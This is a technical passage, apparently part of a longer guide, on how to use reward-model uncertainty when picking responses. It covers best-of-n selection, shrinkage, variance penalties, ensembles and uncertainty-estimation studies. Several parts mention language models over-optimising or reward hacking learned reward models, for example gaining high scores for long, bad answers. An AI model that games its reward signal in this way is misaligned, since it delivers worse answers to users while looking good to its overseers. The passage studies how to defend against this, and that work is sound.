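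4. If the number of candidates has to be large, use a rule whose strength doesn't grow with it, such as soft best-of-n with that β or a random choice from the top fraction of scores. Best-of-Tails is an option with at least 50 candidates, but it offers no protection against a reward model that ranks bad responses first.

5. Read some of the output before raising the strength. For 50 prompts, compare the top-scoring response with a random one from the same pool, without knowing which is which. If scores and quality were unrelated, one side would win 33 or more of the 50 comparisons only about 3% of the time. If the random responses win that often, turn the steering off. If the top-scoring ones do, the result supports steering only up to the pool size in the test, so a larger N needs a new comparison with larger pools.

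## Putting the posterior's uncertainty into the score

A posterior over reward functions gives each response a mean and a variance, but a decoder needs a single score for each response. If the posterior is correct and the goal is the highest average reward, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the mean can only lower that average or leave it unchanged.

### When the mean is enough

Suppose a decoder has N candidates and returns candidate i with probability wᵢ. Let mᵢ be the posterior mean of that candidate's reward. Given the preference data, the expected true reward of the returned response is

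Σ wᵢ · mᵢ.

A response's expected reward depends only on its posterior mean, not on the variances or the correlations between errors. A response with a mean of 1.2 and a very large variance is worth as much, on average, as one whose reward is certain to be 1.2. The best choice is therefore the candidate with the highest mean.

The same argument applies to the objective that the tilted policy maximizes, which is the expected reward minus (1/β) times the KL divergence. This objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior replaces the reward with its posterior mean. The best policy therefore tilts by that mean.

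Selecting more sharply on the posterior mean also never lowers expected reward. As β increases, expected reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, which can't be negative. For the same reason, a score can't be over-optimised if it equals the average true reward of the responses that receive it. In best-of-n, an extra candidate replaces the current winner only if its mean is higher.

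The average is over all the reward functions in the posterior. Only one of them is the true one, and sharper selection may still lower the reward under that function.

### The optimizer's curse and shrinkage

Smith and Winkler named a related problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high, because picking the highest estimate favours options with positive errors. They propose combining each estimate with a prior and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean.

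In the earlier raw-score example, where the posterior mean was half the raw score, the winner of best-of-64 has an average raw score of about 3.3 but an average true reward of about 1.7. Halving the scores removes this gap without changing the winner.

In general, if true rewards have mean μ₀ and variance V, and an estimate s has normal noise of variance v, the posterior mean is

μ₀ + V/(V + v) · (s − μ₀).

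This is shrinkage, which moves noisier estimates closer to the prior mean. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) uses an equivalent formula, in which the shrinkage factor is the correlation between score and true reward times the ratio of their standard deviations. If the correlation is negative, the factor is too, and the best estimate reverses the score's ranking of the responses.

Shrinkage can change which response is chosen when some estimates are noisier than others. With μ₀ = 0 and V = 1, a familiar kind of response with a raw score of 1.5 and noise variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 1.2. An unusual response with a raw score of 2.0 and noise variance of 1 has a posterior mean of 1.0, so the order reverses. The posterior mean already accounts for the uncertainty, so a further penalty would count it twice.

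Most neural reward models don't produce scores with this kind of shrinkage. The Laplace method of Yang and colleagues, for example, attaches a variance to the ordinary score without changing the score itself. A penalty can partly make up for the missing shrinkage among high-scoring responses, where both lower the score. Among low-scoring responses, shrinkage raises a noisy estimate, while a penalty lowers it further.

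### Three scores from one posterior

The table compares three ways of scoring two responses, with β = 1 and k = 1. The belief about each response's reward is a normal distribution, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for response A, and a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 for response B.

| Score | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | B |
| Mean minus k standard deviations | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
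| (1/β) · log of the average of exp(β · r) | 1.02 | 1.70 | B |

The penalty overturns the mean's choice at any k above 0.25, so k = 1 is far from a marginal setting in this case.

The exponential average is easy to use by accident. An engineer uses it whenever they draw several reward functions from the posterior, compute the weight exp(β · r) under each, and average the weights. For a Gaussian belief with variance v, it equals the mean plus βv/2. The βv/2 term is the same bonus for spread that let bad responses take over in the earlier two-model example. At β = 3, B's score rises to 2.70, while A's is 1.06.

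Averaging over the posterior can also move the choice toward B or away from it, depending on whether the averaging comes before or after the rescaling. In a pool containing only A and B, soft selection on the means at β = 1 returns B 55% of the time. Averaging the exponential weights and then rescaling them raises this to 66%. Rescaling under each sampled reward function and then averaging the probabilities lowers it to about 54% if the errors in A and B are independent.

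### Reasons to be cautious anyway

The result for the mean assumes that only average reward matters. A Bradley–Terry reward measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much damage a bad response does.

Someone who minds low rewards more than they value high ones can use a utility of −exp(−a · r), where a larger a means a stronger aversion. With Gaussian beliefs, maximising its average is the same as maximising

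mean − a · v/2.

This gives a principled penalty, though on the variance instead of the standard deviation. With this penalty, A scores higher than B once *a* exceeds 0.42. The exponential average is the same formula with the sign of *a* reversed, so it suits someone who likes risk. Seeking risk might be sensible when choosing which responses to send to annotators, but hardly when answering a user.

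Risk aversion matters more when errors are shared across responses to different prompts. If the errors in A and B are independent, B is truly worse than A 42% of the time. Suppose a decoder faces 10,000 such choices and always picks B. If the errors are also independent from prompt to prompt, the average gain is almost certain to be close to 0.2. If the same error affects every prompt, there is a 42% chance that the decoder is wrong all 10,000 times, and making more choices does not reduce that risk. The expected gain is 0.2 in both cases, so a correct posterior mean is still enough for someone who cares only about the expected gain.

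A wrong posterior is the most serious problem, because its mean is no longer the best estimate. In the two-model example, a correct posterior would have given responses with extreme scores a low mean, since almost all of them were bad. A variance penalty can correct such a mistake only if the variance is high on the responses that the reward model overrates. The χ² penalty described earlier doesn't need the variance, because it limits how far the decoder moves whatever the responses are.

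### Caution in gridworlds

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a penalty reverses a decision. The method, QVIRL, infers a posterior over rewards from an expert's behaviour instead of from pairwise comparisons. In a small gridworld, the learner knows the reward of every tile except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which doesn't determine which of two routes is best from a certain corner.

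With rewards set to the posterior mean, the route through the unknown tile has a value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the agent goes through the tile. Setting rewards to the mean minus two standard deviations lowers the value of going through the tile to 2.7, and the agent takes the detour. If the detour's value barely changes, the agent switches at a penalty of about one standard deviation. The choice depends on the attitude to risk, and the example doesn't settle which route is really better.

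In a larger test of whether caution improves returns, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random gridworlds and compared policies that maximise the average return under a posterior with policies that maximise the average over its worst 10%. They estimated the posterior with their own method, with a slow sampler called ValueWalk that draws from the exact posterior, and with an older approximation called AVRIL. Returns are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100.

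| Posterior | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | True return, using the mean | True return, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

Penalizing uncertainty made little difference or lowered performance by a few points when the posterior was good. With AVRIL's badly overconfident posterior, it improved the policy from worse than random to mediocre. This fits the theory, in which a penalty that greatly raises average reward is a sign that something is wrong with the posterior mean.

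Good interval coverage didn't guarantee that caution would work as intended, either. Bajgar and colleagues also evaluated the policies under ValueWalk's posterior, and found that caution based on ValueWalk lowered expected return by about 4 points and raised return in the worst tenth of cases by 2. Caution based on QVIRL lowered expected return by 17 points and raised return in the worst tenth by less than 1, though QVIRL's intervals covered the truth just as often. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL is less accurate in the tails of the posterior than at its mean, and a cautious policy depends on the tails.

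### Ensembles and Laplace approximations

For language models, the first common substitute for a posterior was an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Their average is the score, and their disagreement stands in for the standard deviation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested ensembles in the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues. It combined the members' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, and found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation.

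Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but that a language model could still over-optimise all the members at once. If every member has learned from the same data that longer answers are better, they will agree in scoring a long, bad answer too highly.

Agreement between members can be very misleading. Suppose five members each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. The error in their average then has a variance of 0.84, but the variance between members, which is all an engineer can see, averages only 0.2. Adding members hardly helps, because the error variance of the average can't fall below 0.8.

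Yang and colleagues tried the Laplace approximation in best-of-n. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards and the training labels, and a 70-million-parameter model was the learned reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They subtracted either k standard deviations or k times the variance from the score.

The true reward started to fall at large N when no penalty was used. Adding a penalty gave considerably better results, and the two forms of penalty performed about equally well. The average penalty also grew with N, so the variance was higher among the responses selected at large N, which are the ones a penalty has to affect in order to help. Since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, the gain came from choosing different responses.

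An ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single model. Yang and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving each member its own Laplace variance. They treated the members' errors as independent, which divides the average variance by the number of members. With the five correlated members above, that calculation would give 0.2 instead of 0.84.

### Comparing ways to estimate uncertainty

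*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods under the same conditions. One trains an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, and another trains an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of weights added throughout the model. A third scores a response repeatedly, switching off random features each time, and measures how much the score varies. The fourth puts a single Bayesian linear layer on top of frozen features.

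In the Bayesian linear layer, the variance for a response with features z is zᵀH⁻¹z. The matrix H is a prior term plus the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over the training pairs, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. A response has a high variance if its features rarely differed within training pairs. In this simplified version, H does not depend on which response the annotators preferred. The variance therefore measures how much relevant data there was, and stays low even where annotators were consistently wrong.

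*RewardUQ* tested models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three preference datasets. It counts a comparison as confident when the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap, then scores methods higher for confident correct answers and lower for confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear layer led in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method, and the two methods with frozen features did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

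Bradley–Terry training does not fix the zero point of a reward model's scores, so each member of an ensemble can end up with a different one. Suppose one member gives two responses scores of 1.0 and 1.2, and another gives them 3.0 and 3.2. They agree completely about the comparison, yet the ensemble's standard deviation is 1.4 for each response. Worse, a difference in zero points can cancel out a real disagreement about a response, making the ensemble look certain. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training term that keeps each member's scores centred on zero.

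The study deliberately measures the uncertainty estimates without running a decoder or training a language model on them. It shows which estimates separate right from wrong comparisons on a benchmark, but not which would improve the achieved reward.

### Uncertainty that adapts to examples or users

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* uses a reward model with two outputs, utility and confidence. The standard of quality can change, because the model infers it from example comparisons that the user supplies with the prompt. The model's posterior is over the probability that one response beats another, not over reward functions. The gap in utility between the two responses sets the posterior's mean, and the confidence outputs set how narrow it is.

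Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. The paper also reversed some of the examples and checked whether the model's choices reversed in the same proportion. The average mismatch fell from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64. This mismatch measures how closely the model follows mixed instructions, although the paper calls it a calibration error. When all the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, the model learned that standard too, with up to 89% accuracy.

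Most of the improvement in calibration came from a term in the training loss that pulls the distribution towards uniform. With 16 examples, the calibration error was 0.25 without the term and 0.13 or 0.14 with it. But the weight on the term also determines how confident the model becomes. The paper's formula for the ideal output implies that a weight of λ makes one observed preference count as 1/λ observations. With the paper's main settings and eight examples, one preference counts as 80. The confidence is therefore partly a design choice, and a decoder shouldn't treat it as a direct measure of the evidence.

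The paper multiplied the utility by the confidence in reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 53.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 51.4% when trained with a conventional reward model and 50.4% when trained with an exact check of the answer. With a stronger pull towards uniform, the figure was 50.2%. The paper did not test the utility alone, so it is unclear how much the confidence contributed.

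*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) deals with uncertainty about the user. Its reward is a weighted sum of shared reward functions, which might capture qualities such as brevity or formality. The method uses a few of a user's comparisons to infer a Gaussian distribution that represents that user, then derives the weights from it. More comparisons make the distribution narrower.

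During training, the spread among the shared functions tempers the predicted preference. If the weighted gap between two responses is μ and its variance is v, the model predicts a preference probability of

σ(μ/√(1 + πv/8)).

For a gap of 2, the predicted chance of winning is 88% with no variance and 78% with a variance of 4. The variance moves the prediction towards 50% but never past it, so it can't change which response is predicted to win. It affects decoding only indirectly, by making ambiguous comparisons count for less in training.

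That indirect effect was useful. On the dataset with the most varied users, the method predicted 95.3% of preferences correctly, compared with 90.4% for one shared reward model and 92.6% for the same method without the tempered loss. It also gave the largest gains in best-of-n win rate on a dataset of real users, even for those with only three to five comparisons. Calibration error fell by 39% and 68% on two datasets, though the smaller reduction is within the variation between runs. On a third, calibration improved with less data per user and became slightly worse with more.

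### Zhang and He on personalised best-of-n

Zhang and He test most directly whether variance helps when selecting a response. Their tasks are to write headlines, paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and posts in a particular user's style. A 4-billion-parameter model writes 30 candidates and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model picks one. The true reward is ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with what the user wrote.

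They compared a global reward model trained on all users with two kinds of model trained separately for each user. One of these predicts only a score and learns by squared error. The other also predicts a variance v, and its loss for a response with true reward y and predicted mean m is

½ · log v + (y − m)²/(2v).

The model can raise v where it can't predict y, which reduces the influence of those examples on m. This v describes label noise given the input, not posterior variance, so it need not be large on unfamiliar responses.

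On paper titles, the global model did no better than random choice. Its scores correlated negatively with the true reward in 46% of the queries, which is close to the half expected by chance from a useless score. But the correlations averaged 0.30 when positive and −0.26 when negative, about twice what chance would produce with 30 independent candidates. The score seems to have helped on some queries and hurt on others, and the two effects nearly cancelled. The per-user models had another problem, because for some users the version without a variance gave everything almost the same score.

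Zhang and He combine these failures in a formula for best-of-n:

achieved reward ≈ μ + ρ_eff · S · √(log N),

ρ_eff = (1 − q) · [(1 − h) · ρ₊ − h · |ρ₋|].

Here μ is the average reward without selection, and S is a scale that they fit to the curve for perfect selection. The other four quantities come from the reward model: q is the share of users for whom the score is nearly useless (a correlation below 0.1), h is the share of queries with a negative correlation, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on the positive and negative queries. For paper titles, the measurements were:

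| Reward model | q | h | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | ρ_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.26 | 0.035 |
| Per-user, score only | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0.090 |
| Per-user, with variance | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0.307 |

Perfect selection has a ρ_eff of 1, so ρ_eff is also the predicted share of the possible gain. Averaged over the five tasks, learning a variance lowered q from 15% to zero and h from 25% to 6%.

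The formula's predictions were within 2.9% of the observed ROUGE on average. The error is larger relative to the gain from selection, because most of the ROUGE score is there without any selection. On headlines, selection raised ROUGE from 0.129 to 0.179, so an error of 2.8% of the total is about a tenth of the gain. The formula also assumes that true reward is linear in the score, so it can describe a curve that rises, falls or stays flat, but not one that rises and then falls.

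Performance may also have fallen at larger N when Zhang and He reduced the training data. With a tenth of each user's data, the model that learned a variance fell from 0.134 on headlines at N = 5 to 0.130 at N = 30. With half the data, it fell from 0.145 at N = 15 to 0.141 at N = 30. These drops are small, but they suggest that learning a variance doesn't remove the need to limit N.

With all the data, and with a written description of each user's style in the prompt, the model closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random and perfect selection at N = 30. In the main set-up, which put examples of the user's writing in the prompt instead, it closed about half the gap on headlines. Measuring similarity in meaning instead of word overlap gave the same ranking of the reward models on headlines.

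All these gains came from choosing the candidate with the highest mean. Zhang and He also tried using the variance when choosing. The table gives ROUGE on headlines at N = 30, where a random candidate gets 0.129 and perfect selection gets 0.230.

| Selection rule | ROUGE |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.179 |
| Mean minus 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations | 0.178, 0.175, 0.169 |
| Mean plus 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations | 0.179, 0.178, 0.174 |
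| Mean, after removing the most uncertain 10%, 20% or 30% | 0.173, 0.171, 0.168 |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 0.157 |

No rule that used the variance beat the posterior mean alone. Zhang and He conclude that the variance isn't calibrated well enough for selection, although elsewhere they call it well calibrated because its rank correlation with the size of the error is 0.73. A simpler explanation is that the size of an error doesn't reveal its direction, and the variance can improve the average result only if uncertain responses are systematically overrated or underrated. Penalties and bonuses both reduced the score here, as one would expect if the mean was already about right.

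This doesn't contradict the benefit Yang and colleagues found. Their reward model was tiny, learned from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, and scored up to 12,500 candidates instead of 30. Its mean was probably much too high for the top-ranked candidates. A variance penalty could help correct this because the variance came from an approximate posterior and was meant to grow on unfamiliar responses.

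### What calibration tests miss

To test calibration, researchers usually group comparisons by predicted probability and check how often the predictions are correct. If a reward model assigns 80% probability to its predictions in a group, about 80% of them should be correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and observed accuracy across groups. For rewards with known true values, the corresponding test is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals.

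A good result shows that the stated uncertainty is about right on average over the test set, but that uncertainty may still be uninformative. A model that always predicts 50% has a calibration error of zero if every comparison appears in both orders, and intervals wide enough to contain any value always contain the true one. For this reason, *RewardUQ* counts confident correct answers.

Selection causes a bigger problem. In the raw-score example, an interval of 1.645 on either side of the raw score contains the true reward for exactly 90% of ordinary responses. For the winners of best-of-64, it contains the true reward only about half the time, because selection favours responses whose raw scores are too high. The interval around the posterior mean contains the true reward 90% of the time for both groups. The difference between the two intervals therefore appears only when coverage is tested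 on the winners.

That test can use the labelled pools that were used to set the strength. For each prompt, it compares pairs of responses from the top few at the intended N, matched to have similar means but different variances. If the higher-variance responses are worse, a penalty should raise the achieved reward, and k can be tuned along with the other settings, starting from zero. If they are equally good, the mean is enough for average reward, and the only remaining reason for a penalty is an aversion to bad outcomes.
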